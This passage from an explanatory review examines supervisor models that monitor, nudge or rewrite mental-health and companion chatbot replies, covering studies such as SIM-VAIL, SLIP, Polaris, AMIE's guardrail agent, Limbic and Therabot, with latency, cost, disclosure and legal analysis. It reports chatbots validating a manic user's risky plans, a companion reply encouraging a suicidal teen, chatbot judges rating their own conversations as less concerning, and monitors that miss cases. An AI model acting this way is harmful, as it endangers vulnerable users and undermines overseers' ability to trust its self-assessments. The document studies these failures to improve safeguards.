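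The researchers say this rules out the possibility that Claude did well only because related models tested it. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the 3.02 comes from the original test with Anthropic's models. The other chatbots apparently didn't face GPT-5 as a tester, which might have changed their scores too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably the safest of the nine, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

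Four of the tested chatbots also served as judges, and they rated their own conversations 0.9 points less concerning, on average, than the other three judges did. The researchers found no general leniency towards other models from the same company. A model that supervises its own replies is therefore likely to miss some problems that a different model would catch.

The nine chatbots came out between May 2024 and September 2025, so the comparison is already dated. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations about suicide risk, using replies collected in September 2026. No published study appears to have repeated SIM-VAIL's rewriting experiment on models that recent.

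### Replacing one bad reply

For that experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues looked in each conversation for the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour, as long as the conversation continued after it. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only two conversations with such a reply. For the other eight chatbots, 518 of the 720 conversations qualified, but the published results cover only 482.

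The researchers then made two versions of each conversation, one that kept the bad reply and one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced it with a calmer one. For example, a user with mania might say that he wants to put his savings into an invention and that sleep is for ordinary people, and the chatbot might tell him that his energy is a gift. In the rewritten version, the chatbot says it can hear how excited he is and asks whether the money could wait until he has slept. The same simulated user and the same chatbot then continued both versions without further intervention.

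Over the next five replies, concerning behaviour was 0.41 points lower in the rewritten version, probably because the chatbot's replies stayed consistent with the calmer one, just as Claude's can stay consistent with an older model's mistakes. If so, a bad reply harms the user who reads it and also makes the chatbot's later replies worse.

The effect is small. A later reply that would have scored 7 would still score about 6.6, so one rewrite doesn't make an unsafe chatbot safe. A supervisor would have to keep checking replies and probably rewrite many of them. However, the 0.41-point reduction doesn't include the most direct benefit, that the user never sees the original bad reply. The simulated users also kept pressing for unsafe replies, whereas real users might let a calmer conversation stay calm.

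The effect shrank by an estimated 0.03 points per turn over the five turns, which could be chance. But five turns is short compared with the weeks Allan Brooks spent talking to ChatGPT, and the experiment can't show whether any benefit would remain the next day.

The researchers also tried rewriting the user's message just before the bad reply, so that the user sounded less certain and more open to help. The chatbot's answer to this calmer message was much less concerning than its answer to the original. Relative to how much the results varied, this effect was about four times as large as the effect of replacing the chatbot's reply. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this experiment measured the chatbot's immediate answer to the changed message, while the other measured what the chatbot did after the user had written again.

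No product can make a user write a calmer message. It could secretly pass a softened version to the primary model, but the model would then be answering something the user never wrote. The result still suggests that these chatbots depend heavily on the user to keep the conversation safe. A supervisor can change only the chatbot's side of the conversation, where the measured effect was smaller.

In the five-turn comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, wrote the replacements and scored the later replies, which other chatbots wrote. Those chatbots may have adopted some of the replacement's style, which Claude may favour when scoring. Neither check with OpenAI's models covered this experiment.

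### Finding the right moment

Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that products could use a classifier to detect when risk starts to rise and edit the reply before the user sees it, but they didn't build or test one. Their experiment used finished conversations, so they could score every exchange and go back to the first bad one.

A live supervisor could calculate the same kind of score, since it depends only on the latest message and reply, but how well it would work as an alarm is unknown. Almost three-quarters of the conversations with those eight chatbots contained a qualifying reply, because the simulated users were trying to get one. Such replies would be far rarer in ordinary use, so most alarms could be false, as they would be with SHIELD. In a control test, the chatbots' behavior was much less worrying with psychologically healthy simulated users, but the researchers don't report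 how often a reply to these users would have set off an alarm.

It is also unclear which replies deserve an alarm. In a Microsoft-funded study, 27 doctors rated 375 of the exchanges from 1 (safe and appropriate) to 10 (clearly harmful). When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. If two doctors with that level of agreement each picked the 20% of replies that most needed rewriting, their lists would overlap by only about 40%, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, compared with 20% by chance.

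The doctors' ratings agreed slightly better with the model judge (r = 0.49) than with each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician. That is fair, but it also means that developers have no firm standard for setting the supervisor's threshold, since doctors may disagree about whether a rewrite was needed.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the doctors saw only one message and one reply from each conversation. When a psychiatrist rated whole conversations, his ratings agreed much more closely with the automated scores, at 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect. He was one of the paper's lead authors and had helped design the test, so he and the automated judge may have used similar criteria for what counts as concerning. It is also plausible that clinicians can agree that a conversation went wrong without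 agreeing on which reply a supervisor should have stopped.

### Rewriting for real users

Neither PAIR-SAFE nor SIM-VAIL involved anyone seeking help, so their results can't show whether a rewritten reply makes a person feel better or act more safely. In the nearest study with real users, *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), 106 smokers talked to MIBot, a chatbot that uses motivational interviewing. A second copy of the underlying model, the moderator, checked each reply before the smoker saw it. If a reply might encourage self-harm, which could include a suggestion to smoke, MIBot wrote a new one and the moderator checked again, up to five times.

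Ali and colleagues deliberately made the moderator sensitive and accepted many false alarms. This is reasonable when a flagged reply is rewritten, because a false alarm delays the reply and replaces one acceptable version with another. The moderator always approved a reply within four new attempts.

A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But the researchers had mostly chosen people with low confidence, whose scores would tend to rise a little anyway. They also didn't test MIBot without its moderator, so the moderator's contribution is unknown. They could measure it by turning the moderator off for half of the participants, which may be acceptable when the main danger is a careless remark about cigarettes. It would not be acceptable with suicidal users, so researchers would have to compare two safeguards instead.

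## Journals and health care, and the cost in time

Smokers using MIBot had to wait while the moderator checked each reply. A diary app can avoid this delay because its analysis begins after the writer has finished. The problem is worse for health-care companies because some of their assistants talk to patients by phone, where even a short silence is awkward.

### Four stages for a diary entry

For about ten weeks from December 2025, a Korean journaling app ran a supervisor that chose whether to do nothing, check in gently or respond to a crisis. *SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) describes its two parts. SLIP sets how strongly the supervisor responds, and ETHICS attaches short tags to each entry, such as "hopelessness" or "growth". The gentle response, called soft, might include a comment on the writer's energy and the question "are you sleeping well and taking breaks?" The crisis response, called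 hard, shows the writer crisis resources and logs an alert for the app's operators.

In the first stage, a language model scores the entry from 1 to 5 on how vividly the writer expresses emotion and on how much drive the narrative has, whether happy or sad. Fixed rules then set the response. Two scores of 1 lead to a hard response, because the writer may be numb and inactive. Two scores of 4.5 or more lead only to a soft one, because the writer may be manic or just having a very good week. A score of 2 or less on either scale also leads to a soft response.

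The second stage uses the tags, which can make the response stronger but not weaker. If there would otherwise be no response, an isolation tag triggers a soft one, while a self-harm tag triggers a hard one. Before using a crisis tag, the system checks that it fits the rest of the entry. In one cheerful entry, a Korean phrase meaning "according to one's philosophy" set off a child-abuse tag because it includes the letters of the word for "abuse", and the check removed the tag.

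In the third stage, another language model reads entries that the first stage flagged as suspicious. It can cancel the response if it classifies the writer as healthily absorbed in something. This is the only stage that can weaken a response, and it reflects Kim's principle that a supervisor shouldn't treat high energy as an illness.

The fourth stage reviews the past seven days. Soft responses on three days in a row, or on five of the seven days, trigger a hard one. After a recent hard response, even an ordinary entry gets a soft one.

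Ten people wrote 68 entries during the trial period, and SLIP could respond to 36 of them. It gave no response to 32, a soft response to four and a hard response to none. Kim reasonably takes this as a sign that SLIP doesn't interrupt people too often. But the results give almost no evidence of whether SLIP catches emergencies, because there may have been none. Even if SLIP gave hard responses to 8% of entries in the long run, a sample of 36 would contain none about 5% of the time. The fourth stage also had few entries to use, since the average user wrote only once every ten days.

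### Eight days that looked like enthusiasm

To test more serious cases, Kim ran 91 entries by five fictional writers through the system. One of the writers kept a diary for 30 days and had a manic-like episode from day 9 to day 16. She slept two to four hours a night without feeling tired, spent more than $1,500 on impulse and stopped taking her medication. On day 14, after two hours of sleep and a $500 purchase, she wrote that she could get 100,000 YouTube subscribers, and the system tagged the entry "flow-state".

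SLIP didn't respond on any of the eight days. Her score for emotional intensity never rose above 4, so the rule for high energy didn't apply, and the third stage never read her entries. Her cheerful tone also kept the warning tags from changing the result. SLIP gave a hard response only on day 20, when her mood had collapsed and she wrote that she didn't know why she was alive.

Kim then added three tags, for grandiosity, impulsive spending and high energy despite little sleep, and tried three models.

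| Model | Manic-like days caught, out of 8 | Healthy energetic entries wrongly flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 0 |

The smallest model didn't assign any of the new tags, so they made no difference to its results. GPT-5 caught two days through the tags and four by scoring the entries higher in the first stage. But it took 75 seconds per entry instead of 3, and cost 4.5 cents instead of 0.2. These results come from entries by one invented writer, and Kim warns that they may vary between runs, so the difference between five days and six means little.

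Looking across several journal entries may work better than using a larger model, and Kim also favours this approach. One short night followed by a shopping trip is ordinary, but this went on for eight days, which is the warning sign. A small model could record how much the writer slept and spent, and a simple rule could look for a pattern across the week.

The system also had trouble with indirect language. In entries by a fictional writer in crisis, keyword matching found only 40% of the suicidal thoughts, while the tags found all of them. But when a different fictional writer wished that "tomorrow morning wouldn't come", no part of the system reacted.

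The app analyses each entry after the writer submits it, so even a 75-second analysis wouldn't keep anyone waiting. The delay could still matter in an emergency, because the writer may have put down her phone before the crisis resources appear, though the app could send a notification. A chatbot, by contrast, would lose most of its users if it took 75 seconds to answer each message.

### The specialists behind a phone call

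The American company Hippocratic AI makes Polaris, a voice assistant that phones patients about their medicines, appointments and recovery but doesn't diagnose illnesses. In *Polaris*, Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) describe a primary model that talks to the patient while specialist models follow the conversation. One checks medicines, another checks test results, and another decides whether a human needs to take over.

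Polaris makes the patient wait for a specialist only when the next reply depends on the specialist's answer. For example, if a patient asks whether her blood test was normal, the primary model needs the result before it can reply. In other cases the primary model keeps talking, and the specialist's findings become a note for a later reply. The system deletes notes that are no longer relevant, so the primary model doesn't bring up a question from five minutes ago. If the patient speaks again, the specialists restart with the new words.

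By April 2026, Polaris had more than thirty of these supervisors. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates with and without them. OpenAI hasn't published a similar comparison for its router.

| Area | GPT-4o | Polaris's main model alone | With the supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
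| Medicines | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Bringing in a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |

If these figures are right, the supervisors removed about 99% of the main model's errors in each area. But Hippocratic AI measured its own product, using audits of patient calls rather than a controlled trial. A rate of 0.01% is also very hard to measure. If auditors found one error in 10,000 cases, the true rate could plausibly be more than five times as high.

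The results may not apply to conversations about loneliness or delusions. A supervisor can check a dose against the patient's prescription, but no record gives the right answer to "You're the only one I can talk to now." The last row is the most relevant because a distressed caller may need a human, but it covers only the decision to involve one, not the quality of what Polaris says in the meantime.

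More than 1,100 nurses and 130 doctors tested the earlier version of Polaris by posing as patients, and they rated it about as highly as human nurses overall. This test was less realistic. Nurses and doctors know how to describe symptoms, so they may be easier to understand than a frightened patient in a noisy room.

### Google's guardrail agent and a doctor watching live

Google's research system AMIE interviews patients about their symptoms. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a second model, called the guardrail agent, reads every reply before the patient does. It is designed to stop AMIE from giving individual medical advice before a doctor has approved it. If a draft tells the patient what illness she has or what to take for it, the guardrail agent revises the draft. To limit the delay,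 it may revise a reply at most three times.

In 60 simulated consultations with actors, the guarded AMIE avoided such advice 90% of the time. Under the same rule, nurse practitioners and physician assistants avoided it in 91.7% of consultations, and doctors in 71.7%. The guardrail agent let advice through in six consultations, even though it had a detailed definition and many examples. Vedadi and colleagues report results only for the whole system, so the guardrail agent's contribution can't be separated from that of AMIE's own instructions.

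A rule against medical advice is also easier to define than a rule against deepening someone's despair. The actors' scripts told them to ask for a diagnosis, but they knew they wouldn't get one, so a worried patient might press harder than they did.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a different version of AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. A human doctor watched each chat over a video call and could stop it if the patient seemed likely to harm anyone, became very upset by the AI, was at risk of medical harm or asked to stop. No doctor had to stop a chat.

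This is encouraging about AMIE, but it isn't evidence for a supervisor model. The clinic's staff had already decided that these patients didn't need emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded anyone whose main complaint was about mental health, because earlier studies hadn't tested AMIE on such complaints. Live supervision by doctors also takes up a doctor's time in each chat, which removes much of the reason to use a chatbot.

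### Limbic's claims and its trials

Limbic, a British company, makes a therapy app with a supervising layer between the user and the language model. The layer checks the user's messages for signs of a crisis, adjusts the model's instructions, and checks the model's replies. If it detects a crisis, it directs the user to crisis services. Limbic's *Our Science* calls the layer its "clinical brain" and cites its certification as a Class IIa medical device. Certification means that the product has met regulatory requirements, but it doesn't show how many crises the layer misses.

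Two randomised studies provide better evidence. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) tests the layer more directly. In this study, 227 people had therapy sessions with either an ordinary language model, the same model with Limbic's layer, or a human therapist. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the transcripts. The models with the layer scored 43% higher for skill in cognitive behavioural therapy than the models alone.

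Unlike the PAIR-SAFE and EmoGuard experiments, this one compared a model with and without supervision in conversations with real people. The main safety question remains open, because skill in ordinary therapy is different from noticing that someone is in danger. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, and newer models may have less to gain. Limbic's own researchers led the study.

Limbic also reports that 52% of the app's users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. The comparison wasn't randomised. The layer is most active in structured therapy sessions, so the users with the most exposure had chosen to do the most therapy. They may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with.

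The second trial gives a reason to doubt that the layer caused the difference. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly gave 540 adults either Limbic's app or a digital workbook for six weeks. The app group opened their program 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and used it for 3.8 times as long, but their anxiety and depression didn't improve more. The two groups reported similar numbers of adverse events. McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, so the crisis detector was probably rarely needed. Everyone in the app group had the layer, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the app.

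### Therabot's staff read the messages afterwards

The researchers who tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, used people instead of a second model. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the study as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. The researchers gave 106 people access to Therabot for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group.

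The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reported that staff read Therabot's messages before users received them, but National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, which summarises the published trial, says staff read them after they were sent. The second account is more plausible, because staff contacted participants to correct bad replies, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had received them.

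Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct Therabot. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected only about one reply in 2,100, though they may have missed some bad replies.

Reading afterwards kept the chatbot fast and still put a person in touch with users who needed one. It worked for about a hundred users, but it couldn't undo the effect of a bad reply that someone had already acted on. It also wouldn't be practical at ChatGPT's scale, since OpenAI's small team can't read all of its flags.

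### Ten seconds before the first word

Suppose a chatbot needs six seconds to write a reply. If the app streams the reply, the user sees the first words after about half a second. If the app holds the draft while a supervisor spends two seconds checking it, she waits eight seconds. PAIR-SAFE's Judge sent back about one draft in three. If a revision takes another six seconds, the average wait becomes

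6 + 2 + (1/3 × 6) = 10 seconds.

This is 20 times as long as with streaming. The average combines two-thirds of users who wait eight seconds with a third who wait 14. If the supervisor works well, the longer waits come in the hardest conversations, because those drafts need the most revision. A user who has just admitted that she is thinking about suicide would then look at an empty screen for 14 seconds.

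Repeated revisions make the wait much longer. With the same timings, three revisions, each followed by another check, would bring it to 32 seconds. A limit on revisions like the guardrail agent's is therefore sensible, but the developer must also decide what the user sees if the last revision is still unsafe.

There is even less time on the phone. Mukherjee and colleagues aim for Polaris to start speaking within about a second. Detecting that the patient has finished and transcribing her words takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds, the language model takes about 0.5, and producing the voice takes another 0.1 to 0.2. A two-second check would roughly triple the pause, but Polaris still has time for very short checks. When a patient seems to have said a single word, another model takes a tenth of a second to check whether it was mistranscribed, such as "now" as "no". This reduced errors on such answers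 from 2.4% to 0.2%.

Developers can avoid most of the waiting by checking at a different time, but the user may then see something the supervisor would have stopped.

| When the supervisor checks | Example | Added wait | What the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app shows the reply | Google's guardrail agent | Several seconds or more | Only checked replies, though the supervisor can miss problems |
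| While the primary model is replying | Mind Companion | Little or none | One reply written without the supervisor's advice |
| As each part of the reply appears | GAUGE | 2% to 3% of the running time | The beginning of a bad reply |
| After the conversation or entry | Therabot's staff, SLIP | None | A whole bad reply, or a late response to a crisis |

*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a therapy chatbot with a talking avatar that starts writing its reply while other models are still analysing what the user said, so the analysis can influence only the following reply. That delay is acceptable for noting that a user lives alone, but not for noticing that she plans to kill herself. If the system detects a crisis, it ends the conversation, shows emergency numbers and doesn't let the user continue until a clinician has reviewed the case. This may protect her from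 a bad reply, but a false alarm also cuts her off from the chatbot, which is especially harmful at night when no clinician is available.

This arrangement works better for less urgent advice. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes a background model that tracked the time and signaled when the chatbot should move from building rapport to discussing the problem. That advice can arrive one reply late without causing problems.

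Streaming classifiers are meant to protect the user without a long wait. Suppose the primary model starts writing after half a second and produces 50 tokens (words or word fragments) a second, which the app releases in groups of 50. If a classifier takes a tenth of a second to check each group, the user sees the first words after 1.6 seconds. She won't notice the later checks, because the classifier can check one group while the primary model writes the next. But the first check covers only about 40 words. Groups of 150 tokens would give the classifier more context, but she would wait 3.6 seconds for the first words.

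GAUGE, which reads the primary model's own word probabilities, would add less than 0.2 seconds to a six-second reply. However, Park and colleagues measured its accuracy by combining the scores from a whole reply, so it may be less accurate with only the first sentence. GAUGE also needs access to those probabilities, which a company that rents its model may not have.

A developer can also hold only the replies most likely to need checking. Suppose the hypothetical detector described earlier reads each user message first. If 0.05% of messages are worrying, the app would hold about one reply in 96 and stream the rest. The added wait would average about a tenth of a second per reply. But the detector would miss one worrying message in ten, and the reply to it would go out unchecked.

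OpenAI reduced the wait differently when it changed its router to send distressed users to a faster model.

### Reading the same conversation again

Live supervision takes computation as well as time. The supervising model has to process the conversation before it can judge it, and if it rereads the whole conversation after each message, it processes the early messages many times.

The AI chaperone described earlier reads the whole conversation five times after every message. If a conversation has 20 messages of 100 tokens each, the chaperone reads 100 tokens after the first message, 200 after the second and so on, up to 2,000 after the last. In total it processes

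5 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 5 × 100 × 210 = 105,000 tokens,

although the conversation itself is only 2,000 tokens long. The chatbot reads the conversation only before each of its own ten replies, which comes to about 10,000 tokens. The chaperone costs about ten times as much because it reads twice as often and five times on each occasion.

The difference becomes very large in long conversations, because doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the reading. Supervising a conversation of 2,000 such messages would require about a billion tokens, which would cost a developer about $1,000 at $1 per million tokens. The people who talk to a chatbot for months, and who may most need a supervisor, would be by far the most expensive to supervise.

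Much of this work is unnecessary. The five readings are identical, so a developer can process the conversation once and ask for five answers, which reduces 105,000 tokens to 21,000. The software can also store its work on the earlier messages and process only the new one. This is easiest when one machine handles the whole conversation, but many services send each message to whichever machine is free, and that machine then has to process the history again. Polaris accounts for where the work is stored when it assigns each call, mainly to keep the delay short.

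Checking less often also saves money. Each of EmoGuard's three advisers would read the 20-message conversation only three times. Together they would use 10,800 tokens, and the manager would add a few more. Reading only the last 20 messages would limit the cost of each check, and a short running summary, like ChatGPT's safety summaries, could preserve older warning signs using few extra tokens.

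## What users are told, and whether the chatbot stays in character

Even a supervisor that is fast and cheap to run can fail if users resent what it does. ChatGPT users who noticed the router complained mainly that nobody had told them about the switch and that the chatbot no longer sounded like the one they knew. Telling users about the switch can make the change in character more jarring, because a notice that another model wrote the reply, though honest, interrupts someone who was absorbed in talking to a character.

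### Four levels of disclosure

When a supervisor intervenes, the product can tell the user nothing, disclose the intervention if she asks, label the affected reply, or address her openly in a voice distinct from the chatbot's.

| What the product discloses | Example | What the user can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ChatGPT's safety summaries | Complain about the reply without knowing its cause |
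| An answer on request | The router during the test that Turley announced | Ask, if she suspects a switch |
| A label on the reply | "GPT-5 used" | See which reply changed, though not why |
| A second voice | SHIELD's warnings | Read the reply and the objection, and judge both |

One reason to disclose more is respect for the user. People choose their words to suit the listener. A man who tells a companion chatbot about his marriage would probably like to know that a second model is advising it on how to respond, just as he would want to know if a friend were getting advice through an earpiece.

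These interventions are also hard to keep secret. Users found the name of the router's undocumented model in ChatGPT's data, and Claude's reminders appeared in its visible reasoning. Someone who discovers one hidden intervention may start to suspect every reply that sounds a little different.

Disclosure also helps users correct mistakes, such as a safety summary that attributes a man's suicidal thoughts to his sister.

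The arguments against disclosure are mostly about people in crisis. Someone who has just written that she wants to die may take a notice as proof that she said something wrong, and close the app. A notice could also teach someone hiding a plan to avoid the words that attract attention.

Much of this risk comes from giving the reason for the intervention at the worst moment. The neutral label suggested earlier for the router would avoid this, and a developer could also explain the system when the user signs up. Nudges probably don't need a label each time. EmoGuard advises its character at every check, so its labels would soon mean nothing. A block does need an explanation, because the user can already see that something has gone wrong.

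### Experiments with labels

Most experiments on labels test whether people respond differently to a message labelled as written by a person than to one labelled as written by an AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 people. According to Hebrew University (2025), participants rated the same AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them.

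*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* comes closer to the case of an altered reply because it labelled some advice "human + AI". In a study of 1,050 people, those who saw this label rated the advice as less empathic (d = 0.26) and less reliable (d = 0.29) than those who saw the label "human". Both effects are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher empathy rating than one from the "human + AI" group about 57% of the time.

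*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found that the text mattered more than the label saying who wrote it. In the first experiment, 641 people read relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4, and the label was sometimes false. The table gives the average rating for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Actual author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
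|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Festor and colleagues conclude that they found little evidence of a bias against AI labels. But the AI label lowered the rating of GPT-4's advice by 0.22 points compared with the human label, or about 0.23 standard deviations, which is close to the effect in the medical study. The two studies reached different conclusions partly because Festor and colleagues used a stricter test of statistical significance.

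*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when both were accurately labelled. The AI's replies were better on average, which offset the negative effect of knowing they came from an AI.

Suspecting AI involvement may do some harm even when a reply has no AI label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people found supposedly human replies less empathic the more they believed that AI had edited them. However, some readers may have suspected AI because the reply felt cold.

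No chatbot user in these experiments learned that a second model had changed the chatbot's reply. This may matter less to users who already know they are talking to software. In Festor and colleagues' medical study, people rated "AI" and "human + AI" advice about equally, as if what mattered was whether AI was involved at all. But a notice during a crisis also implies something about the user. The study's participants read advice meant for somebody else, so their ratings can't show whether a notice would embarrass the person it concerns.

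Losing a choice may matter too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) states its main finding in its title. It concerns the choice between a human and an AI, but subscribers who selected GPT-4o and got a different model also lost a choice.

Researchers could test notices safely with people discussing ordinary worries. They could randomly show each person no notice, a neutral notice or one that mentions distress, then measure how many people continue and how much they confide. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.

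### How an intervention breaks a persona

Suppose a user has talked for months to a companion chatbot called Marlow, a sardonic ship's captain, and one night she writes something bleak. Each kind of intervention would affect the character differently.

A redirect may replace Marlow's voice, so that the captain suddenly recommends a breathing exercise in the tone of a leaflet. The developer can make the change less abrupt by giving the second model Marlow's description and the earlier conversation. A rewrite may also flatten his voice, and his later replies may copy the flatter style.

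After a nudge, the model playing Captain Marlow still writes his replies, but a note asking for warmth may make him sentimental. A block removes him from the conversation. A warning leaves his words unchanged but adds a message in a different voice. Retraining may change him in every conversation at once, and the user can't undo that by changing the subject.

Some of the earliest evidence of how people react to breaks in character comes from users of Replika before the app used large language models. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) analysed 14,081 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about Replika, written between the app's launch in 2017 and January 1, 2021. They used keywords to select this sample from about 158,000 posts and comments, and to sort it into four kinds of fault, such as technical failures and lost history, and a fifth category for the language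 of intimacy.

The word "scripted" came up 1,378 times, compared with 789 for "bug". Users disliked noticing that their companion was reciting a prepared line. A supervisor that inserts the same crisis text each time would give them that experience when they had hoped for a personal answer.

Vidler and Middleweek emphasize that half of the records contained intimate language, such as "I love", but they seem to have included records because of such language, which would raise the share. By their figures, only 976 of the roughly 8,000 records that mentioned a fault, or about 12%, also contained intimate language.

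In December 2020, an update wiped the history users had built up with their companions. The number of posts tripled over the following weeks, and Vidler and Middleweek describe the reaction as grief close to bereavement. They base this description on their reading of the posts. The automated sentiment score fell to 0.102 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is still slightly positive and higher than the average for any of the four kinds of fault.

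Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 caused a better-known crisis, and the #keep4o posts that Wu collected were a response to another change a company made for all users. A supervisor usually changes one reply at a time, so the loss is smaller, but the change tends to come just after the user has written something painful. Vidler and Middleweek want companies to consult users before changing a companion and to ask for consent repeatedly, not only at sign-up. A supervisor can't ask permission in the middle of an emergency, but the app could ask users in advance how they would like it to step in.

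### Notes that keep a character stable

A chatbot can also gradually lose its character without a supervisor, as the conversation gets longer and the opening instructions lose influence. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested whether notes during the conversation could prevent this. Four language models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, the same four models scored how strongly the student showed ADHD symptoms, from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the model was losing its assigned character.

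The researchers tried three kinds of note to the model playing the student. The first was a fixed two-sentence reminder to remember its persona. The second, called reinjection, repeated the whole persona description. For the third, a separate monitor model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote two to four sentences on what to correct. Each note was visible to the student model for one reply only, and never to its conversation partner.

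| Note | Average score at the first check | At the last check | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Fixed reminder | 26.6 to 26.9 | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| Reinjection | 26.2 to 26.3 | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| Specific correction | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the decline after the second check, when the notes could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the students with specific corrections lost 7.7 points, about 61% less than the 19.9 lost by those without notes.

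The timing of the notes mattered less than their content. Reminders and reinjections worked about equally well overall on a fixed schedule and when the system waited for the score to change. The fixed schedule used three notes per conversation, while waiting typically used four or five. Leins and colleagues suggest that a system that waits can respond only after the character has drifted. This gives some support to EmoGuard's regular checks as a way to keep a persona steady, though a fixed schedule is still a poor way to catch a sudden crisis.

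The 87% probably overstates how well the specific corrections work, because the monitor received scores for each symptom from the same judges that the researchers used to measure success. The researchers also tested these corrections only with the system that waits. The result may not apply to a companion whom a user has known for a year, which is a different kind of character from a distracted student.

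Even so, the method could help a supervisor keep the chatbot both safe and in character. The supervisor's note might read, "Marlow has stopped teasing her. Let him joke about the coffee, then ask whether she has eaten today." Researchers could also use the same kind of scoring to test the claim that EmoGuard preserves its characters, since that claim is so far supported by only one exchange.

### When the character is the harm

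A note that restores Marlow's jokes would work just as well to restore the possessiveness of a vampire character who has started to mellow. If the user chose the vampire because he wants her all to himself, staying in character means telling her that her friends don't understand her.

A supervisor could let a chatbot playing a vampire keep the castle, the old-fashioned speech and most of the sulking, but intervene when the character makes demands on the user's real life, such as asking her to cancel dinner with her sister, hide their chats or stop taking her medication. This test wouldn't be enough for Sewell Setzer's last exchange with his chatbot, because its reply, "please do, my sweet king", made sense within the story. When a user's words could also refer to his own death, the chatbot should step out of character and ask what he means, even if this interrupts the story.

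Jealousy may be so central to the vampire's character that little of him would remain without it. A supervising model that made him a little less jealous every night would gradually replace the companion she chose while letting her believe nothing had changed. If she is an adult, it would be more honest to tell her what the app will no longer let him say and let her decide whether to keep talking to him.

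For minors, legislators in two states have largely made this decision. New York's new law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars chatbots from presenting themselves to known minors as a human or living character, even a fictional one. They also may not imply a personal relationship with a minor or encourage self-isolation or secrecy. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LaCasse's October 2026 article *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. From then on, a supervisor that helped the vampire stay in character with a 15-year-old in New York would be helping the company break the law.

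California has taken a similar approach in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, companies that allow children to use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from simulating romantic interest in them, claiming a special understanding of them or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot must also forget earlier conversations by default, with some exceptions, and only a parent can change this setting. Forgetting is part of the protection for children because it makes a lasting attachment harder to form, although Replika's users grieved when an update erased their shared history.

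### What the law requires companies to disclose

None of the main American laws on companion chatbots appears to require a company to tell users that a second model advised on, replaced or rewrote a reply. The notices they require are about whether the user is talking to a human. The table leaves out New York's second law, which mainly bans features for minors.

| Law | Notice that the chatbot isn't human | What the company must do about suicide risk |
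|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | When a reasonable person would be misled | Prevent harmful content and refer the user to crisis services |
| New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025 | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours | Make reasonable efforts to detect risk, and refer the user |
| Washington's HB 2225, from January 2027 | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Detect risk, including eating disorders, and refer the user |
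| Oregon's SB 1546, from January 2027 | When a reasonable person would think it human | Refer the user, and intervene further if the user continues |
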